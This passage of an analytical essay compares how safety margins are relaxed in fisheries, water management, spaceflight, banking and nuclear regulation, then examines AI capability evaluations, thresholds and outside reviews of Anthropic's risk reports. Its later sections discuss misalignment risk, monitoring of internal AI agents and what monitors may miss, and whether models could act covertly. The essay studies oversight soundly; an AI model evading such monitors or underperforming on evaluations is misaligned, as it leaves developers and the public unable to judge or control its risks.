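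That number came from ICES's own list of options. When the stock is below a trigger of 4.12 million tonnes, the usual formula is

fishing rate = target rate × stock ÷ trigger,

which here gives 0.191 × 2.74 ÷ 4.12 = 0.127, or a catch of 299,010 tonnes. The Faroese government could therefore say, as it did according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*, that the quota followed an ICES principle. What the four left out was a further safeguard for stocks below the danger point, which requires at least an even chance of getting back above it. Under their total, the chance of still being below in 2027 was 57 per cent.

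The EU, which was not party to the deal, set a preliminary limit based on 90 per cent of the ICES advice. The EU industry group Europêche complained that EU fishers were suffering for other countries' irresponsibility. In a letter to an industry advisory council, the European Commission (2026) calculated that the coastal states' quotas added up to about 108 per cent of the total, before counting Russia. Russia then gave itself 67,548 tonnes, and the other members responded by capping Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*. Together the quotas came to roughly 390,000 tonnes, more than double the advice.

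The 2026 catch will exceed the limit by a larger percentage than in any year since the dispute began. Yet governments also made their largest cut that year, and boats will catch around 400,000 tonnes, about half as much as in 2025. The excess alone would suggest that governments had stopped caring about the limit, but the cut suggests that they had become more careful, and the timing of their agreements gives this some support. The UK, Norway and the Faroes agreed on shares in 2024, and Iceland joined a wider deal for 2026, after the stock had lost three quarters of its peak weight. The comfort explanation predicts this late tightening, though long, gradual negotiations could produce the same sequence.

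The latest advice is more optimistic. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, puts the mackerel spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the danger point, and the advised catch for 2027 at 352,938 tonnes. That is twice the previous advice, though NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reports that it is 11 per cent below the catch expected in 2026. In Strong's *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (2026), Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, says the improvement "vindicates" the decision on the 2026 total.

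The Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, attributes the stock's improvement only partly to the reduced catch. A fair number of two-year-olds also joined the spawning stock, which was not the result of government action. ICES had warned that its forecast was sensitive to assumptions about young fish. Salthaug also puts the risk of the stock falling below the danger point in 2028 at 33 per cent, even if governments follow the new advice. This is close to what Dillon and Tinsley call a resilient near-miss, in which avoiding harm makes a risky decision look sound.

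In November 2026 the commission adopted the new figure by majority vote, with Russia against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. A year earlier it had rejected advice to cut the catch by 70 per cent. It accepted the advice once the recommended catch had doubled, although members still had no full agreement on shares. National quotas may yet add up to more than the total, but the comparison suggests that governments find advice easiest to follow when it lets them catch more than they had planned.

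### Surplus water on the Colorado

The rules for sharing the Colorado River show a different way that good years can weaken a limit. Seven American states and Mexico depend on the river, and two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, store water from wet years for dry ones. In January 2001, after wet years had left the reservoirs well stocked, the US interior secretary, Bruce Babbitt, approved guidelines for releasing surplus water, beyond the lower states' basic entitlements. The guidelines were to apply through 2016, according to the Metropolitan Water District's *Colorado River Interim Surplus Guidelines Overview* (2001), a paper for the board of southern California's main water supplier.

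The drought had already begun by then, and hydrologists now date it from 2000. In December 2007, the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision, Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* described the worst eight-year period in more than a century of records. It set the lake levels at which the government would declare a shortage and extended the surplus rules to 2026. The government had adopted rules for sharing a surplus almost seven years before it adopted matching guidelines for a shortage.

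This was mostly a planned adjustment. The guidelines tied surplus deliveries to the level of Lake Mead, so deliveries would stop as the lake fell. The margin was one motive, but California had also long been taking more than its basic entitlement and wanted time to cut back.

Surplus water probably caused little of the damage, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* reports that consumption and losses such as evaporation typically exceed the river's flow. Full reservoirs let users run that deficit for years before anyone went short, much as a large mackerel stock let governments argue over shares. The same report dates the cuts in deliveries to Arizona, Nevada and Mexico from 2020, two decades after the drought began. The stored water had allowed the harder decision about who should permanently use less to be put off.

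### Limits that held in good years

Some catch limits hold even when fish are plentiful. The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* reports that EU ministers raised the Baltic sprat quota for 2027 by 44 per cent, in line with scientific advice and growth in the stock. This is a weak test, because the increase could please both the fleet and the scientists. Central Baltic herring is a better test, because ministers raised that quota by 71 per cent but still kept it below the advised catch, and they kept a three-month closure during spawning. Nobody yet knows how the herring stock will respond.

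An agreed total can also fail to limit catches if states do not agree on how to divide it. In October 2026 the north-east Atlantic states accepted the scientific totals for two other abundant fish, blue whiting and Atlanto-Scandian herring, at 25 and 10 per cent above the previous year's advice. Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили* reports that they still could not agree on shares. The same kind of disagreement led to mackerel quotas that exceeded the advice.

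In the Bering Sea, a legal cap on the combined catch of bottom-dwelling fish keeps the Alaska pollock quota below what scientists would permit in years when pollock are plentiful. The fishery remains one of the largest in the world. The cap restrains the fleet most when the stock is largest, which is when people would be expected to worry least about overfishing. One government controls those waters, so the cap does not depend on trust between rival states.

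The New England fleets that Wiedenmann and Jensen studied also mostly stayed within their catch targets, even though assessments greatly overestimated the size of several stocks. The apparent safety margins misled the managers who set the quotas but did not cause crews to exceed them.

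## Does the same happen in spaceflight, banking and nuclear power?

In fisheries, poor fish counts, rival fleets and political pressure usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which weakened a limit. Accidents and bank failures leave clearer records because official investigators write down what people had measured, what they concluded from it and when.

### A safety factor of three

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle into orbit. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. Hot gas was never supposed to touch the rings, but from the second flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found that it had burned part of one away. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through a joint on *Challenger*, and all seven people aboard died.

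Before that launch, officials had argued that the ring seals had a safety factor of three despite the erosion. They reasoned that gas had eroded a ring to a depth of only a third of its radius on a flight a year earlier, while in a test a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, objected that they had misused the term. Engineers define it as

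safety factor = load that breaks the part ÷ largest load expected in use.

A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing. The shuttle's designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion meant the joint was behaving in a way they did not understand, and the depth of past erosion was no guide to the depth of the next. Engineers had a formula for predicting erosion, but Feynman pointed out that some of the measurements it was based on were twice what the formula gave.

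The shuttle's flight record was also weak evidence of safety. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 had failed. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth flight. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79 per cent at a risk of 1 in 100, and 38 per cent even at 1 in 25, so 24 successes were not enough to confirm the managers' estimate. Yet Feynman found that the criteria in flight reviews had gradually become less strict.

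The best-known account of how this happened is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She argued that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time they found erosion, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded the decision. The next case then looked normal if it was no worse than the last, and when it was somewhat worse, they widened the range of erosion they accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. It resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, except that people at NASA recorded and approved each step.

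Critics think Vaughan understated the role of power. Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, objected that a cultural explanation hides how managers overruled engineers. On the eve of the launch, with near-freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it. Vaughan saw even this reversal as conformity, because NASA's reviews required numerical proof and the engineers' data looked weak.

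The official record gives the critics some support. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, cost was the main concern of the board that chose Thiokol in 1973, and the board ranked the company last of four on design and development. Pressure to economise therefore came long before any record of safe flights. The readings also got worse in 1985, when gas burned through one ring and damaged its backup. NASA formally barred further launches until it had dealt with the problem, but the manager responsible for the boosters waived the bar for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

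Vaughan's account works well for the years when the damage was slight, but it is weaker for the last months, when the evidence of danger was growing and NASA kept flying.

### Ten years without premiums

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. The fund is a buffer, and the indicator is its *reserve ratio*, its size as a percentage of the deposits it insures. The target in the 1990s was 1.25 per cent.

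After a wave of bank failures, even the safest banks paid 23 cents a year for deposit insurance on every $100 of deposits. The FDIC's history of its rates shows that the banks' insurance fund reached its target at the end of May 1995. The lowest rate then fell to 4 cents and, from January 1996, to zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank and Thrift Deposit Insurance Premiums* reports that banks also received refunds.

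In 1996, Congress then made the exemption compulsory by prohibiting the FDIC from charging well-managed, well-capitalised banks for deposit insurance while the fund was at its target and likely to stay there (Federal Register, 2006). More than nine in ten banks paid nothing for the next ten years. Banker & Tradesman's *FDIC to Charge for Deposit Insurance* says that nothing like this had happened since the fund began in 1933.

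The rule itself prescribed relaxing this safeguard, so no official had to bend it. The change depended on the ratio of the fund's money to the deposits it covered, which took no account of how risky the banks' loans were becoming. In 2006, near the end of the housing boom, the FDIC reported that no bank had failed so far that year and that its stress simulations had raised no significant concerns.

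At the end of 2007 the FDIC's deposit insurance fund held $52.4 billion, or 1.22 per cent of insured deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit and Share Insurance*. Two years later, after the financial crisis, its balance was minus $20.9 billion, after subtracting money set aside for expected bank failures. Insured depositors lost nothing, but the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance, about $45 billion, when many banks could least afford it.

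Even a small premium would have covered most of the fund's later shortfall, though it would not have prevented the failures. The fund's balances and ratios imply that insured deposits averaged about $3.3 trillion between 1996 and 2006. A premium of 5 cents per $100 would have raised roughly $1.6 billion a year, or $18 billion over the eleven years before interest. That rate is less than a quarter of what the safest banks had paid in early 1995.

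Some people saw the problem early. In 1997 the economist Sherrill Shaffer argued in *Deposit Insurance Pricing* that the high premiums had been an overreaction to past losses and that cutting them almost to zero was another overreaction. Congress restored the FDIC's power to charge all banks while times were still good, and the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, wanted to build up the fund before trouble came. But the FDIC announced at the time that most banks had credits for past payments that would cover all their premiums for 2007.

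Bankers gained from the exemption and welcomed it, so lobbying may have helped to shape the law. The timing still suggests that the full fund played a part, since the fund reached its target in May 1995 and the rate for the safest banks fell on 1 June.

### A bank with plenty of capital

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, looked safe by the usual measure until shortly before it failed in March 2023. At the end of 2022 its parent company reported core capital of about 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, against a requirement of 7 per cent. But the bank had bought long-dated bonds when interest rates were low, and their value had fallen as rates rose. Because it said it would hold the bonds until they matured, accounting rules let it leave about $15 billion of these losses out of its capital. The omitted losses were nearly as large as its total equity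 of about $16 billion. When depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, the bank could no longer wait for the bonds to mature.

Congress and the Federal Reserve had also loosened the limits. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed eased its own rules for mid-sized banks. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked the Senate for such a change in 2015, arguing that the bank's business was low-risk. In his case, the lobbying cannot be separated from the appearance of safety, because he used that appearance as his argument.

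That April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own part in the failure. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little about the weaknesses they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. When the bank's own model showed that it had exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which reduced the risk shown by the model without the bank selling anything.

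The effect of the lighter rules is less certain. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review as saying that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The review also blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog counted this among the review's most interesting but "most nebulous" conclusions. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rapid rate rises.

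Both sides could be right, since higher rates caused the losses and stricter rules might have exposed them sooner. The capital ratio was a poor indicator of this danger, so enforcing it strictly would have achieved little. Supervisors had better information in their own findings but were slow to use it.

### Fewer inspections for safer reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees about 95 American reactors, is relaxing its checks because the plants have performed well, and nobody yet knows the result.

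In July 2025 the agency told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of the average number. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) then set out the staff's plan for larger cuts. Routine inspection at a typical site would fall by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The cuts would range from 30 per cent in reactor safety to 56 per cent in emergency preparedness.

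The performance data behind the plan are good. Since 2000, the yearly number of accident precursors, events that leave a reactor closer to serious damage, has fallen by about 60 per cent. The average yearly number of inspection findings above the lowest level of safety significance has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before. Since 2020, sudden shutdowns have averaged about half their rate in the system's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Shutdowns are especially useful evidence because they occur whether or not an inspector is looking.

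These figures are weaker evidence that plants need less inspection. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that performance had improved while inspection hours stayed roughly constant, and that this "warrants a reduction in oversight". But steady inspection could also have helped produce the improvement. The hours were not constant, either. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* notes that they peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, so the good results since 2015 followed the period of heaviest inspection. King's paper concedes that the staff could not calculate how many hours the agency needs.

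The agency's own data also show that fewer checks lead to fewer findings. The number of minor problems inspectors found hit a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Staff recognised this and gave those counts less weight when judging overall performance. But when deciding what to cut, they still paid particular attention to procedures that had produced few findings. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC official who defended the cuts partly on the grounds that mature programmes "don't yield a lot of findings".

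*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) explains why inspection findings that look minor can mislead. Engineering inspectors try to establish how close equipment is to failing, and most of what they find looks minor because nothing has failed yet.

The NRC is also changing what counts as a finding. Under the new criteria, a problem must generally have had some actual effect before inspectors record it as more than minor. According to King's paper, "losses of margin" will be minor if the equipment remains operable. Operators must still correct such problems, but fewer of them will appear in public reports. Inspectors would classify something like a partly burned O-ring by whether they thought the joint still worked, a judgement that NASA got wrong.

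Good industry-wide figures can hide a problem at one plant. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin liner. The NRC's performance indicators for the plant had shown no problem. Crowell cites the case as evidence that individual operators can slip even in a mature industry. The 2026 plan reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing survey results and industry performance. The cut may be sensible, since many plants have replaced their reactor lids since 2002, but Davis-Besse shows that severe damage can build up while the indicators are satisfactory.

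The commissioners approved the plan in March 2026 and cut engineering inspections further. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records their decision to hold the new engineering inspection every three years instead of annually. That reduces it from 175 hours a year to about 58, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy). Engineering inspections averaged 280 hours a year under the old programme, so the overall cut to them is 79 per cent. The commissioners also kept a smaller version of a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, which adds back about 35 hours. Together these changes would bring total inspection time to about 1,163 hours a year, 42 per cent below the old level, unless the NRC uses the saved time for other checks.

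Crowell and Marzano had voted for the staff's plan but wanted the engineering inspection to stay annual until a review had shown that it worked. The staff themselves had warned that inspectors might miss some hidden defects and take longer to notice early signs of decline. The commission also suspended a planned review of the old engineering programme, so it will have no finished evaluation of that programme to compare the new one with.

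### Safe plants or political orders?

The NRC was also required by a 2024 law to find improvements in its inspections, and in May 2025 President Trump directed it to "reduce unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The agency is moving staff from oversight to licensing new reactors, and Crowell recalled that investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had blamed a similar preoccupation with licensing.

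Outside critics focus more on politics than on the data. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator, and compared the risk with Japan's before the Fukushima disaster, when officials let the operator inspect itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to a related decision to phase out mock attacks run by the agency. Even so, an NRC employee worried about the cuts told Nilsen that they were unlikely to lead to another major accident, though inspectors might miss things.

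The plants' good performance probably made the cuts easier to defend, but the political orders better explain why the cuts came in 2025 and 2026. The plants had already been doing well for a decade, and the NRC had reduced inspection only gradually from its peak.

The new procedures took effect on 1 July 2026, and NRC staff aim to assess them by December 2028. By then, some plants may not have had their first three-yearly engineering inspection. A fall in minor findings will mean little, because the NRC has raised the threshold for recording them. Shutdowns and accident precursors will be better evidence. But *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) reports that the industry has asked the agency to drop two performance indicators, those for complicated shutdowns and safety-system reliability.

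Inspections would not tighten again automatically. The commission's decision allows the staff to readjust them after "a significant decline in safety performance", but does not specify how large a decline counts as significant. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the staff can now make most such changes without a commission vote. This could make it faster to restore stricter inspections or to cut them further.

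### How the four cases compare

In all four cases, someone stood to gain from relaxing the limits, so the better test is again how people responded when the readings turned bad. The FDIC raised premiums sharply, as one would expect if good readings had caused it to relax the limits. NASA waived its own launch constraint, which suggests that pressure was the more likely cause.

| Case | What people measured | What they relaxed | Time until the harm showed | Better explanation |
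|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Depth of O-ring erosion; safe landings | Criteria for approving a flight | About four years from the first erosion | A comfortable reading at first, then pressure |
| Deposit insurance | Fund as a share of insured deposits | Premiums for most banks | About 13 years | A comfortable reading, written into law |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Capital ratio | Rules for mid-sized banks; firmness of supervision | Under five years from the 2018 law | A misleading measure, with lobbying that relied on it |
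| Nuclear inspections | Shutdowns, precursors, serious findings | Inspection hours; threshold for recording problems | Not yet known | Political orders, made easier by good readings |

The NRC, its critics and the industry have all stated their positions on the nuclear cuts before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody has to work backwards from a disaster.

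## What margins do AI evaluations show, and how far can they be trusted?

Nuclear regulators can judge their plants partly by counting sudden shutdowns. AI developers have no equivalent for most of the dangers in their safety frameworks, because the catastrophes they worry about have not happened. They rely instead on tests of what a model can do. Like a high estimate of a fish stock, a low score suggests that danger is far off, and it affects how closely people check the model afterwards.

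### From a danger to a decision

A rule-out evaluation starts from a *threat model*, an account of who or what might cause a catastrophe and how. The developer picks an ability that the catastrophe would require and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would be dangerous. It then designs a test of the ability, runs the model on it and compares the score with the threshold. The developer uses the gap between the two to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

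In early 2025, Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The company was watching for an ability that would cut the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more. Nobody can measure that saving without staging attacks, so Google tested the model on hacking tasks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did well enough to cross the company's alert threshold.

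The score is the only figure in this procedure that comes from observing the model. The threshold depends on a judgement about how much help an attacker would need, and the distance between the score and the threshold is informative only if the tasks resemble real attacks. Fishery managers have a similar problem with catch rates, but they can check them with a survey vessel.

A rule-out evaluation is most informative when the model fails. If an attack requires a skill that the model lacks, the model cannot carry out the attack alone. A pass proves much less, because real attackers have to do many things that a test leaves out. Testing models on tasks easier than a real attack is therefore sensible, and it works well while models are weak. Once models pass the easy tasks, the developer can no longer rule out the danger and has learned little about how close it is. Google was in roughly that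 position with biological risks in October 2026.

### What a low score leaves undone

Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, a model that stays below the alert threshold for an ability is not examined more closely. Google also has less reason to test often if the model is far below the threshold and progress is slow.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides the work in a similar way. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes automated tests from "deep dives", slower studies that may bring in outside experts. OpenAI sets scores on the automated tests that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold, so it has little reason to investigate a model that scores far below them. The thresholds also determine which safeguards a model needs. A model with "High" capability needs them before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them while it is still in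 development. A model below both thresholds can be released without either set of safeguards.

The timetable in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends less on scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, including two in 2026, in February and August. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what the company plans for the point at which AI doubles the pace of its research. It would record all critical development work, use AI to search the records for threats from staff or the models themselves, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically check its models' aims. Under this policy, the margin mostly affects when protections are due, since they can wait longer if that point seems further off.

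Outside review can also be delayed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one. METR has reviewed parts of the reports at the company's invitation.

Companies can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, abilities that improve after the test, safeguards that people find ways around, and how accurate similar assessments have proved in the past. The last allowance is the correction for retrospective bias that Ray Hilborn says many fishery managers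 already make. But the code does not say how large the margin should be, so a company can comply with a small one.

The code also reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks the company has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known feature that would add to the risk. The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects, and it need not send regulators the six-monthly update required for its most capable models.

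The exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a fully tested model, since repeating every test would cost a lot and reveal little. It is riskier when the old model already answered nearly every benchmark question correctly. If both models score 97 per cent, the new one may still be much more capable, because hardly any questions are left to reveal a difference. The code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude tests like that, but a company has to notice that the test has stopped working. Any mistake in the assessment of the old model also carries over to the new one.

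### A mark of 85 per cent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threat models: misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend; the production of chemical and biological weapons; and AI that speeds up AI research. The third shows a margin most clearly. If each model helps to build the next, new models arrive sooner, and people have less time to check one before it starts work on its successor.

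Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach the threshold for this danger. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to observe, or expect, as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Zinner sets out further conditions for the second route. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

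The August report contains two indicators that give very different impressions. On an internal research test, the company's best models scored 50.3 and 62.8 per cent, against a threshold of 85. The better model was 22.2 points short and had beaten the other by 12.5, so about two more gains of that size would cross the threshold. Those gains might come quickly, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But a percentage score is a poor measure of the remaining distance, because the questions a model still gets wrong are probably the hardest, and nobody knows whether the next gain will be as large.

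The other indicator, the pace of research itself, showed a much smaller margin. The company judged that AI had so far made its research much faster, but "by less than a factor of 2".

Another measure shows how fast such a reading can change. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that sorts the company's research work by how much of it AI does. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, with people overseeing. In February 2026 Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work, and a reader of that figure would reasonably have thought that AI was nowhere near running research. By August it led 26 per cent, though Anthropic says it was not fully autonomous in any area.

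### Opinions in place of scores

Anthropic had to rely on measures like these because, as The Next Web reports, its clearest evaluations had saturated. A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer measure further improvement. A developer can replace it with a harder test, but good ones take time to build. In the meantime, the developer may ask its own staff what the model can do.

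In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk", because few people had answered, the questions were coarse and their framing was doubtful. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

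Small staff surveys are weak evidence of what a model can do, because they can miss people who disagree and the respondents may all be wrong. Suppose 15 people answer and none of them thinks the model could do a researcher's job. If the 15 were a random sample, up to 18 per cent of all staff could still think so, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports carries some weight when many outsiders are using a model, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release it.

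METR also pointed out that the argument covered full automation but left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. By the autumn, this had become the main question.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In its October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR described the report as far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

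Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it suggested only minor changes to the wording and method, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The finding matters here because it means the apparent margin provided most of the protection. A company whose safeguards would contain even a very able and hostile model could misjudge that model's abilities and still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's report concludes only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment is severe, pervasive and undetected. Its argument depends more on such a model being very unlikely to exist, and on the models lacking strong abilities to do harm covertly.

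Anthropic has substantial safeguards on its internal AI agents. According to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system checked each action before the agent carried it out. Of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, the system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These figures don't show how much the monitors missed. METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public report.

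### 1.97 is less than 2

METR had much better access for its November work. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied unpublished data on training, computing power and test scores at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, the cutoff date for the models assessed in Anthropic's report.

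The public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. At that rate, a year's work would fall about 11 days short of two years' progress, so the public statement was true but didn't show how close the company was to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Still, most of the researchers working on the question at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

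METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the pace three months later. It compared growth before and since October 2025 in Anthropic's own index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic had calculated a speed-up of 1.7 for the system card, the safety document released with a model, of Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

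| Estimate | Speed-up | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 | None in the phrase itself |
| METR, from the private version of that report | 1.97 | Crossing the threshold "plausible" |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Left out the newest models |
| METR, from benchmark scores up to October | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| METR, overall judgement for October | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

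A threshold of 2 lies well inside both of METR's ranges, so the measurements cannot show whether Anthropic was just below the threshold, just above it or some way past it. Fisheries managers face the same problem when the danger point in a stock assessment falls within the margin of error. A cautious manager would then cut the catch without waiting for a better count.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the company was making one extra year of progress per year, AI would account for roughly 0.8 of that extra year. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up.

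The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best objection to the benchmark estimate. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports his argument that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Without that jump, the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than its own earlier ones. METR thinks Anthropic may partly have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

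The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had not removed. Outsiders cannot check this claim, though it may well be true, because METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and the company took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

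Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing evidence of a danger might hasten it. But the company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything about why its research is going well.

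METR's judgement is more credible than Anthropic's own, but METR is not wholly independent. KSL reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR was also free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. If it had not had that right, readers might have assumed that the benchmark estimate was the only evidence.

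### Met by expectation

Anthropic changed its assessment five days after METR published. Zinner traced the changes through three versions of the company's IPO prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

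Anthropic's system card for a new model, Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card describes one model, while the prospectus describes the direction of the whole company.

Allowing expectations to count is better than waiting for scores, because by the time benchmark results reveal a faster trend, the research that produced it is months old. A fishery that closed on a forecast of too few young fish would also act sooner than one that waited until catches collapsed. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to examine than scores. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it removed forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment.

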